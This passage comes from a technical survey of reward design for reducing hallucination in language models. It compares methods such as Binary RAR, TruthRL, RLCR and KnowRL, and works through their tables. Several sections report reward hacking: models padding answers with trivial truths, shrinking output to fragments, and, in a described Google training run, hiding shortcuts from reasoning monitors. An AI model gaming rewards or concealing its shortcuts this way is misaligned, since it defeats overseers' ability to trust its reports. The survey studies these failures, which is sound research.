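$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Before training, the researchers collected up to 10 web pages for each prompt. During training, a search program picked the eight most relevant passages for each new answer, and Qwen3-32B checked the answer against them for contradictions. It checked the whole answer at once instead of claim by claim, which made scoring two to four times faster than VeriScore.

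The two kinds of reward encourage different changes to an answer. Suppose an answer makes 10 claims, of which 2 are false, and the checkers make no mistakes:

| Change to the answer | True claims | False claims | $F/T$ | $F/(T+1)$ | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Add 10 trivial truths | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Remove one error | 8 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0 |
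| Remove both errors | 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Keep one true claim only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |

Under either version of precision, padding the answer with trivial truths raises the reward more than removing one of its errors. The binary reward gives nothing for padding, but also nothing for removing one of two errors, and it gives a single safe sentence the same score as a full answer without mistakes. It also makes long answers risky. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time.

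Binary RAR contains no preference reward and no judge of quality, so only the KL penalty keeps answers useful. In the formula for the best policy, every passing answer gets the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so passing answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. As $\beta$ shrinks, the best policy approaches the reference model with its failing answers removed. Its KL divergence from the reference model cannot exceed $-\log q$, where $q$ is the share of the reference model's answers that pass. Plain precision, $F/T$, has the same limit, because every error-free answer scores 1. The version with the extra 1 in the denominator can move the policy much further from the reference model, because with a weak penalty its best policy concentrates on the error-free answers with the most claims, however unlikely they were before.

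Answers still get somewhat shorter even at this optimum. Suppose the reference model makes 20 claims in 80% of its answers and 5 claims in the rest, with the same 95% accuracy. Removing the failing answers lowers the share of long answers from 80% to 65%.

In practice, training can stray further, because every passing answer gets the same reward and only the penalty distinguishes a full answer from a very short one. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tested different penalty strengths, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers with $\beta$ at 0.001 but stayed informative at 0.003. Their main run on the larger of their two models still used 0.001, so the safe value probably depends on the model. As a second safeguard, they stopped training if performance on any of 10 benchmarks of general ability fell by more than 10%.

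With GRPO, if every answer in a group contains an error, all of them score 0, none is above average, and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward signal. The binary reward therefore works only if the model can already produce some error-free answers.

### The comparison on Qwen3-8B

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, with each of several methods. The hallucination rate in the table is the share of claims in long answers that are not supported by retrieved evidence. GPT-4.1 extracted the claims, and a smaller version of GPT-4.1 checked them. The AlpacaEval column gives length-adjusted win rates.

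| Training | Biographies | WildHallucination | Average | AlpacaEval | Average of 10 general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on factuality pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, quality judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

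The binary reward lowered the average hallucination rate from 61.9% to 37.5%. The paper's introduction reports a fall from 76.2% to 45.8%, but that is for biographies alone. VeriScore lowered the average to 40.6%, and its rate on the WildHallucination questions was nearly the same as the binary reward's. The quality judge made hallucination worse. It rated answers from 0 to 10, and in one example, correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1.

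Binary RAR removed false claims without removing many true ones. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The reward also favours "I don't know" over a wrong answer, which matters more for short questions.

The largest difference was in helpfulness. The AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and by 22.8% with VeriScore. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the larger drop to VeriScore's continuous score, which the model could raise by adding irrelevant facts or trivially true general statements.

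However, their VeriScore baseline rewarded only the share of supported claims, without the quality term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added for this reason. In the Llama experiments, rewarding precision alone also produced a win rate below 50%, and adding the quality term with a weight of 0.1 raised it by 11 points. The 22.8% loss is therefore evidence against precision as the sole reward, which both groups found inadequate, but only weak evidence about the reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues recommend.

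The early-stopping rule is based on several benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, so a run that follows it should not end far below 90% of its starting AlpacaEval score. The VeriScore model ended at 77%, which suggests that the researchers did not hold this baseline to the same limit. Binary RAR's good scores on these benchmarks are also partly a result of the rule, since the same benchmarks determined when its training stopped.

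On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the helpfulness ranking was the same but the gap was narrower. AlpacaEval rose from 41.7 to 43.0 with Binary RAR and fell to 38.4 with VeriScore. The factuality gap was wider. The average hallucination rate fell from 66.2% to 37.7% with Binary RAR and to 46.9% with VeriScore. Binary RAR's advantage in accuracy is therefore more convincing than its advantage in helpfulness.

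Three variants help show which part of the binary design matters. One gave 1 point whenever VeriScore exceeded 0.5, another rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, and a third had the Qwen3-32B checker rate factuality from 0 to 10. All three hurt helpfulness, so neither a yes-or-no score nor a check for contradictions was enough on its own. Binary RAR, the version that worked, combined the two and judged the answer as a whole. None of the variants included a quality term, so it is still unknown whether Binary RAR would beat a continuous score that has one.

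### Rewarding facts the model already knows

A reward can counter omissions directly by checking each answer against a list of what a complete answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built such a checklist for each training question from the model's own knowledge. They sampled eight answers from the base model, split them into claims and kept the important claims that Wikipedia supported. They also used the checked claims to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true without searching for evidence.

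Their reward combines three factual scores with a preference reward:

$$R = a\,R_{\text{recall}} + b\,R_{\text{precision}} + c\,R_{\text{truth}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{pref}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Recall is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly. Precision is the share that the answer gets right among the items it states or contradicts. The truth score averages the small model's estimates over all claims in the answer. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ add up to 1, and the last two terms discourage long or badly formatted output. Scoring an answer takes about 2 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for VeriScore on the same parallel setup, and needs no web searches during training.

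The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B with different weights. LongFact and Factory are sets of questions that call for long answers, and Factory is much harder. The recall column measures the number of supported claims in an answer relative to a target of 64, so it differs from recall of the checklist.

| Weights: recall, precision, truth | LongFact: recall | LongFact: precision | LongFact: win rate | Factory: win rate |
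|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.614 | 0.685 | – | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.729 | 0.672 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.748 | 0.689 | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.776 | 0.704 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.642 | 0.761 | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.633 | 0.793 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Li, Wang and colleagues describe a steady trade-off in which more weight on truth raises precision and lowers recall. On LongFact, however, raising the truth weight from 0 to 0.5 improved both, and recall fell only after its weight dropped to zero. On Factory, the win rate fell throughout. The best weights for easy questions could therefore make answers to harder ones too cautious, or not cautious enough.

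The high win rates need some caution because the opponent is a base model without preference training, prompted with 10 examples. A general assistant would be harder to beat. In the last row, where the truth score was the only factual term, the model lost most comparisons even though the preference reward still had a weight of 0.1. In the Llama experiments, the same weight on a judge's verdict was enough to keep the win rate above 50%. But the preference reward and the verdict come from different models and use different scales, so the two weights are not directly comparable.

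In another of their experiments, rewarding detail raised the win rate, whereas it had lowered it with Llama. They trained a different model, which had 14 billion parameters and prior reasoning training, with FActScore as the reward. Its LongFact win rate against its starting point was 29.6%. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised the win rate to 70.3% and recall from 0.406 to 0.652. One plausible explanation is that this model's answers were sparse to begin with, so extra claims filled gaps, whereas precision training had already made Llama's answers longer.

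Building the checklist from the model's own answers avoids training it to make claims that its knowledge doesn't support. FLAME reports this problem with biographies written from retrieved passages. However, a fact that the base model never mentions in eight attempts does not add to the recall score.

### A penalty that grows with task success

The Chinese company Baichuan trained a medical model using a factuality weight that is adjusted for each answer. The model's predecessor had learned from rubrics, which are lists of clinical criteria with points attached. Once the predecessor met the common criteria, it earned more points by adding rarer clinical details, and it hallucinated more. The obvious remedy is to penalise the share of claims that are false, but *Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) describes two ways a model can exploit this penalty. It can dilute its errors with true but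 trivial statements, or shorten its answers until they contain few claims.

To limit dilution, the developers group claims that mean nearly the same thing and count each group once. They then weight each group by importance:

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k\,e_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $e_k$ is 1 if the fact-checker refutes claim $k$ or cannot settle it, and 0 if it finds support. The weight $w_k$ is the claim's highest similarity in meaning to any sentence of the answer. Grouping stops a model from repeating one safe fact in different words. The weights look less effective against varied trivial facts, because a trivial claim that fills a whole sentence closely matches that sentence and so gets a high weight.

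The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + g\,R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad g = \sigma\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right)$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the rubric score, scaled from 0 to 1. Below a task score of 0.75, the factuality weight $g$ is almost zero, so the model can learn to reason about a case without being punished for saying too much. Above 0.95, the penalty applies almost in full. The developers set these two thresholds after looking at the distribution of task scores.

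The last two columns of the table give the total reward for answers in which 5% or 30% of the weighted claims are false or unsettled:

| Task score | $g$ | Reward with 5% errors | Reward with 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.750 | 0.748 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.796 | 0.777 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.854 | 0.623 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.900 | 0.652 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.950 | 0.700 |

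With few errors, a higher task score always raises the reward. With 30% errors, the reward peaks at a task score of about 0.80 and then drops, so a model that cannot reduce its errors gets the highest reward by answering the medical question slightly worse than it could. This happens because the penalty switches on sharply: at its steepest, $g$ rises 12.5 times as fast as the task score, so whenever the error share exceeds 1/12.5, or 8%, there is a range in which a higher task score lowers the reward. A gentler curve would shrink or remove that range. A fixed weight would avoid the problem as long as the error share didn't change with the task score, but it would also penalise the weak early answers that the developers wanted to protect.

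### Penalising shortcuts in a model's reasoning

Penalties can also change what a model discloses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. No production model came out of the run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

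During training, the model used words related to hacking 61% less often in its reasoning, but features typical of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80.

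Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. The model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues avoids this pressure because VeriScore is applied only to the final answer. But VeriScore counts only claims specific enough to verify, so a model can still escape a penalty by replacing a doubtful date or name in the answer with a vaguer statement, even if the reader needs the detail.

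## How much to penalise a wrong answer against "I don't know"

When a question has one short answer, the model can either answer or decline, which is a simpler choice than it faces in writing a biography. A developer then only has to decide how sure the model should be before it answers, and can derive the weight on errors from that.

### The penalty that sets a threshold

Let a correct answer earn 1 point and "I don't know" earn 0, and let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ lies between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

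$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The denominator is positive, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when $p > t$. The penalty for an error is 1 point at $t = 0.5$ and 3 points at $t = 0.75$. The table gives the expected score for answering.

| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t = 0$) | Error costs 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Error costs 3 ($t = 0.75$) |
|---|---|---|---|
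| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this penalty for tests of language models. (They print the penalty at $t = 0.75$ as 2, but their formula gives 3.) The "no penalty" column shows why. When a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, even a wild guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. Optimising a model for such tests therefore encourages it to guess.

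The American SAT once penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold $t$ in the question and adding it to mainstream tests instead of creating more specialised ones. When the question states $t$, one model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is higher than $t$. Otherwise, a model that suits one threshold will answer too often or too rarely at another.

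The same reasoning applies to any three rewards. If a correct answer earns $a$, an abstention $b$ and an error $c$, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{b-c}{a-c}$$

The confidence threshold for answering stays the same if you add a constant to the rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors, or multiply all three by a positive number. Binary RAR gives 1 point for a correct answer or an abstention and 0 for an error, so its threshold is 1, because answering can never score higher than abstaining.

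### Training with three rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5. The training used GRPO, which compares each sample's reward with the average for its group. If a group of eight samples contains two correct answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average reward is −0.375, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. With five correct answers and two wrong ones, the average is 0.375 and the abstention becomes less likely. A right-or-wrong reward of 1 and −1 would give the abstention −1 in both cases, the same as an error.

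The models were trained on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. A larger model judged the answers against reference answers. The table shows averages over the four sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without retrieved documents.

| Training | Documents | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
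| RLHF | Yes | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Starting model | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| RLHF | No | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention, as the formula predicts. With documents, TruthRL gave 29 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the model trained with that reward, and 8 points fewer correct ones. Only about a fifth of the answers it withheld would have been right, well below the 50% above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Qwen2.5-7B's errors with documents similarly fell from 46.5% to 14.6%, while its correct answers fell by only one point.

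Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which moves the threshold. These results are for Llama on CRAG, with documents. The last two columns give each model's score in percentage points, calculated as correct answers minus the penalty for errors.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
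| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The paper concludes that a reward of 0 for "I don't know" gives the best balance. But its main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so it favours answering above the same confidence threshold as that reward, 0.5. If a wrong answer is penalised three times as much as a correct one is rewarded, the model trained at a threshold of 0.75 does best. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of correct ones, so about 63% of the withheld answers would have been right. This falls between the two thresholds, as expected, which suggests that the weight had roughly the intended effect.

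The threshold also depends on the checker. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with a simple rule, the trained model got no CRAG questions right and declined over 96% of them. They attribute this to the judging model being better at handling partly correct answers. If a strict checker accepts only a share $s$ of correct answers, answering is worthwhile only when $p > t/s$. With $t = 0.5$ and $s = 0.6$, the model must be 83% sure. With the same $t$, it should never answer if $s$ falls below 0.5.

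### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model answer every question and state its confidence $q$, a number from 0 to 1. Their method, RLCR, gives the reward

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is now 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is known as the Brier score. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

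$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

This average is highest at $q = p$, when the model states its true chance of being right, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Accuracy therefore does not conflict with calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average if the model states 60% and 0.27 if it states 90%.

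Too large a penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. With a weight $w$ on the squared error, an answer with honest confidence $p$ earns an average of $p - w\,p(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ over the whole range only if $w$ is at most 1. At $w = 2$, an answer with a 40% chance of being right earns an average of −0.08, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. RLCR's weight of 1 is the largest that avoids this problem. A logarithmic penalty of the same weight doesn't avoid it, because an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn an average of about −0.07. Damani and colleagues point out that such a penalty has no upper limit and can encourage wrong answers.

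RLCR is closely related to the threshold penalty, as *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows. Multiply the threshold rewards by $1-t$, so that a correct answer earns $1-t$ and an error costs $t$. If the model answers whenever $q \ge t$, its average reward over all thresholds is

$$\int_0^q (a-t)\,dt = qa - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[a - (q-a)^2\right]$$

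which is half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains for every threshold at once, and a developer can choose $t$ afterwards by showing only answers with a stated confidence above it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and separately on mathematics. They removed some of the HotpotQA passages so that the model could not always find the answer. To calculate the calibration error, answers are grouped by stated confidence, and the gap between that confidence and the share of right answers is averaged across the groups.

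| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (starting model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
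| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the tasks used for training, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point and made the model's confidence far more reliable. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the HotpotQA model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On unfamiliar tasks, the remaining calibration error is large enough to make a threshold chosen after training unreliable. If a model's confidence is 21 percentage points too high, answers it rates at 75% are right only 54% of the time. RLCR models also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

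### Checking the reasoning too

A model can reach a correct answer through false statements. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a score for the share of factual claims in the model's reasoning that a knowledge source supports. The final answer earns 2 points if correct, 1 if the model refuses and −1 if wrong, and correct formatting earns another point. Under the three answer rewards alone, answering earns more on average than refusing only when the chance of being correct is above two-thirds. But reasoning full of supported claims can score up to 1 point more than a refusal without any claims, which would lower that threshold to one-third.

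The error rate of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 78.0% to 57.7% after training. The test used 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Refusals rose by about the same amount, from 20.3% to 40.7%, and the model got about five questions right both before and after. The trained model still answered 59% of the questions and got 97% of those wrong. The rewards made refusing the better choice for nearly all of the questions it answered, so training stopped far short of the best policy.

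Most of the benefit came from how Ren and colleagues scored the final answer:

| Rewards used besides formatting | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Supported claims only | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Final answer only | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| Both (KnowRL) | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| Both, but a refusal costs 1 point | 78.7% | 20.3% |

Checking the claims without scoring the answer did not reduce errors. Adding that check to the answer reward lowered errors by only 3 points, within the margin of error for 300 questions. On a Chinese version of the test, the same addition raised errors from 41.0% to 58.3%. When a refusal was penalised as heavily as an error, the model went back to guessing. The study's DPO baseline had an 88.0% error rate, but it was trained on a stronger model's answers, so this result is weak evidence about training on human preferences.

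Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, use the sentence scores more directly. Their method, FSPO, gives each sentence of the reasoning 1 point if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores plus 1 point for a correct answer. GRPO normally gives every word of an attempt the same credit. FSPO reverses it for some sentences, making false sentences in successful attempts less likely and supported sentences in failed attempts more likely.

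With FSPO, Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. These gains include the effect of ordinary training on correct answers. On HaluEval, where the model must tell true answers from false ones, FSPO did better than both training on correct answers alone and adding the sentence scores to the reward without reversing any credit. Both FSPO and KnowRL score written reasoning, so they could push a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, as happened in Google's accidental training run.

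### What happens when preference joins the reward

None of these methods includes a preference reward, so their thresholds hold only if nothing else rewards answering. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models penalise abstention and that RLHF rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. The evidence from TruthRL's RLHF baseline is mixed. Across two models, each tested with and without documents, RLHF lowered abstention by less than 3 points in three cases and raised it by 7 in the fourth. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to reward uncertainty, and they seem to have favoured hedging. Raters' instructions may therefore matter as much as their tastes, although users who like agreeable answers may well dislike "I don't know".

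Suppose that people's preference reward for an answer is $d$ points higher than for an abstention, whether or not the answer is right. With a weight $w$ on the threshold score, answering pays when

$$d + w\,\frac{p-t}{1-t} > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > t - \frac{(1-t)\,d}{w}$$

At $w = 1$, a one-point lead for answering over abstaining, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, lowers an intended threshold of 0.75 to 0.5. It lowers an intended threshold of 0.5 to zero, so the model should always guess. To restore the threshold of 0.75, the penalty for an error would have to rise from 3 points to 7. Developers therefore need to measure how much raters dislike abstention before setting the penalty.

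The derivation also does not determine $t$. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of an error, but that this depends on the problem, the application and the users. A quiz game might reasonably use a threshold of 0.5. A tool that reports drug doses might need 0.99, where one error cancels out 99 correct answers.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Other published scores imply a rate above 50% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort.

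A model that often guesses when it doesn't know the answer can still make few errors, because a model that knows more has fewer chances to guess. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly and had the best net score, 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of questions, more than half of those it didn't get right. A hypothetical cautious model that knows 50% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest would be wrong on 2% of all questions. Fable scores higher under the benchmark's own penalty of 1 per error, but the cautious model scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 2.9, which is equivalent to a threshold of about 0.74.

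Models can also guess less often without losing knowledge. On an earlier version of the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

These rates don't show what rewards developers used in training. Wei and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen identical rewards, yet by the same definition, Llama guessed on 34% of the questions it didn't get right and Qwen on 23%.

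## Tests of weighting methods, and when raising a weight fails

Developers raise the weight on a score to increase what it measures, but the score sometimes stays the same or falls during training. The broadest evidence comes from *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026), which compared nine weighting methods on mathematics and instruction-following. It also tested a plain weighted sum and its own method on coding, safety and summarisation. With nearly all the methods, some scores fell while others rose, but only on certain models.

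### Nine ways to set the weights

The first five methods in the table combine the scores into one reward. The other four combine the scores' gradients, the directions in which each score alone would move the model's parameters. The results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Method | How it sets the weights | Instructions followed | Helpfulness | Conciseness |
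|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | It keeps them fixed and equal. | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Dynamic | It adjusts them during training, using each score's gradient. | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Lagrangian | It maximises one score and adds weight to others that miss a minimum. | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | It moves weight to the score furthest below its best value so far. | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
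| PAMA | It solves a problem like MGDA's with rewards in place of gradients. | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| MGDA | It finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which improves every score unless it is zero. | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | It balances the sizes of the gradients, favouring scores that improve slowly. | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Nash-MTL | It treats each update as a bargain between the scores. | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
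| FAMO | It moves weight to the scores whose losses fall most slowly. | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The helpfulness score here measures only word count and reaches its maximum at 150 words. Conciseness gives a point to any answer shorter than the average so far in training, so the two scores conflict over length. Only the Linear and Dynamic methods kept all three scores at about 0.7 or above. The Tchebycheff method collapsed into one-token answers with no helpfulness, although *A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as improving the worst-performing objective.

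### Which scores fell, and on which models

Lu and Jiang ran the nine methods and one of their own on three small models. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, simple rules gave one point each for a correct answer, a visible step-by-step layout (clarity) and conciseness. They count a score as suffering interference if it drops from its peak by more than both the usual noise and 15% of its range while another score improves. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the score that fell. Of those 19 runs, 18 used one of two versions of Qwen2.5. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum showed interference.

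Accuracy also fell in three larger models. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from a peak of 67% to 51%, while Llama-3.1-8B went from 50% before training to 38% after it, and Ministral-8B from 74% to 51%. Qwen3-8B, however, improved on everything, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 31% to 80%. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall when a model assigns little probability to the best answer, but the quantities in their analysis require too much computation for a modern language model.

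Combining the scores caused most of the damage. The smallest Qwen2.5 base model finished at 53.5% when trained on accuracy alone, but at 35.9% when trained on all three scores. With all three, its answers shrank from 989 tokens to 113. The conciseness rule probably contributed, because its threshold falls as answers get shorter, so a length that earns the point early in training may not earn it later.

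A common test for conflicting objectives would have missed this, because the three scores' gradients rarely pointed in opposing directions. Methods that reconcile conflicting gradients therefore had few conflicts to resolve. MGDA's accuracy on that base model fell 42 percentage points from its peak, the largest drop of any method.

### A safety score with no room to rise

The safety experiment used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the summarisation experiment used news articles from XSum. Both started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table compares equal weights with Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, which raises a score's weight when training seems to be neglecting it. The last column gives each score's share of the total weight at the end of COVER's training. Each share started at a third.

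| Score | Before training | Equal weights | COVER | Final weight share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: harmlessness | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 71% |
| Safety: helpfulness | 0.390 | 0.717 | 0.742 | 19% |
| Safety: conciseness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 10% |
| Summaries: coverage | 0.241 | 0.054 | 0.053 | 68% |
| Summaries: faithfulness | 0.155 | 0.794 | 0.737 | 16% |
| Summaries: conciseness | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 15% |

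The harmlessness score was 1 minus the highest probability that toxic-bert, the classifier from the UPO experiments, gave to any kind of toxicity. The model scored 0.999 before training began. COVER more than doubled harmlessness's share of the total weight, but the score did not change because it was already near its maximum of 1.

The scores did not interfere with one another in this experiment, but this does not show that safety and helpfulness are compatible. Toxic-bert measures only offensive language, so a model could keep its safety score of 0.999 while politely complying with every harmful request. Helpfulness was again measured by word count, this time reaching its maximum at 120 words, so its rise from 0.39 to 0.72 means only that fewer answers were very short.

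### A faithfulness score that rewards fragments

In the summarisation experiment, both main scores use the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's summary and a reference summary. Coverage is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, and faithfulness is the same length divided by the length of the model's summary. With equal weights, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, which raised faithfulness fivefold but reduced coverage to almost nothing.

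If the reference has 20 words, a 20-word summary that shares 8 of them in order scores 0.4 for both coverage and faithfulness. A three-word fragment copied from the reference scores 0.15 for coverage and 1 for faithfulness, and also earns the conciseness point. With every weight set to 1, the fragment gets 2.15 and the full summary 0.8. If the other weights stayed at 1, coverage would need a weight above 6.4 for the full summary to score higher. COVER ended with coverage weighted a little over four times as heavily as either of the other scores, which would still favour the fragment.

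The weight also rose too late. Coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, when its share of the weight had reached only 35%. Once a model writes little except fragments, it rarely samples a fuller summary that a higher weight could reinforce.

"Faithfulness" is also a misleading name for this score, which is calculated without the article and so penalizes a summary for including true details that the reference leaves out. The experiment is better evidence about length than about hallucination.

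### When a small step raises a score

Lu and Jiang explain interference with a covariance law, which Shapira and colleagues also use in their analysis of sycophancy. Let $S$ be the combined score. An idealised training step of size $\eta$ multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta S}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the best-policy formula from the first section, with the current policy as the reference model and $\eta = 1/\beta$. For a small step, $e^{\eta S}$ is close to $1 + \eta S$, so

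$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \approx \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(S(x,y) - \mathbb{E}[S])\big]$$

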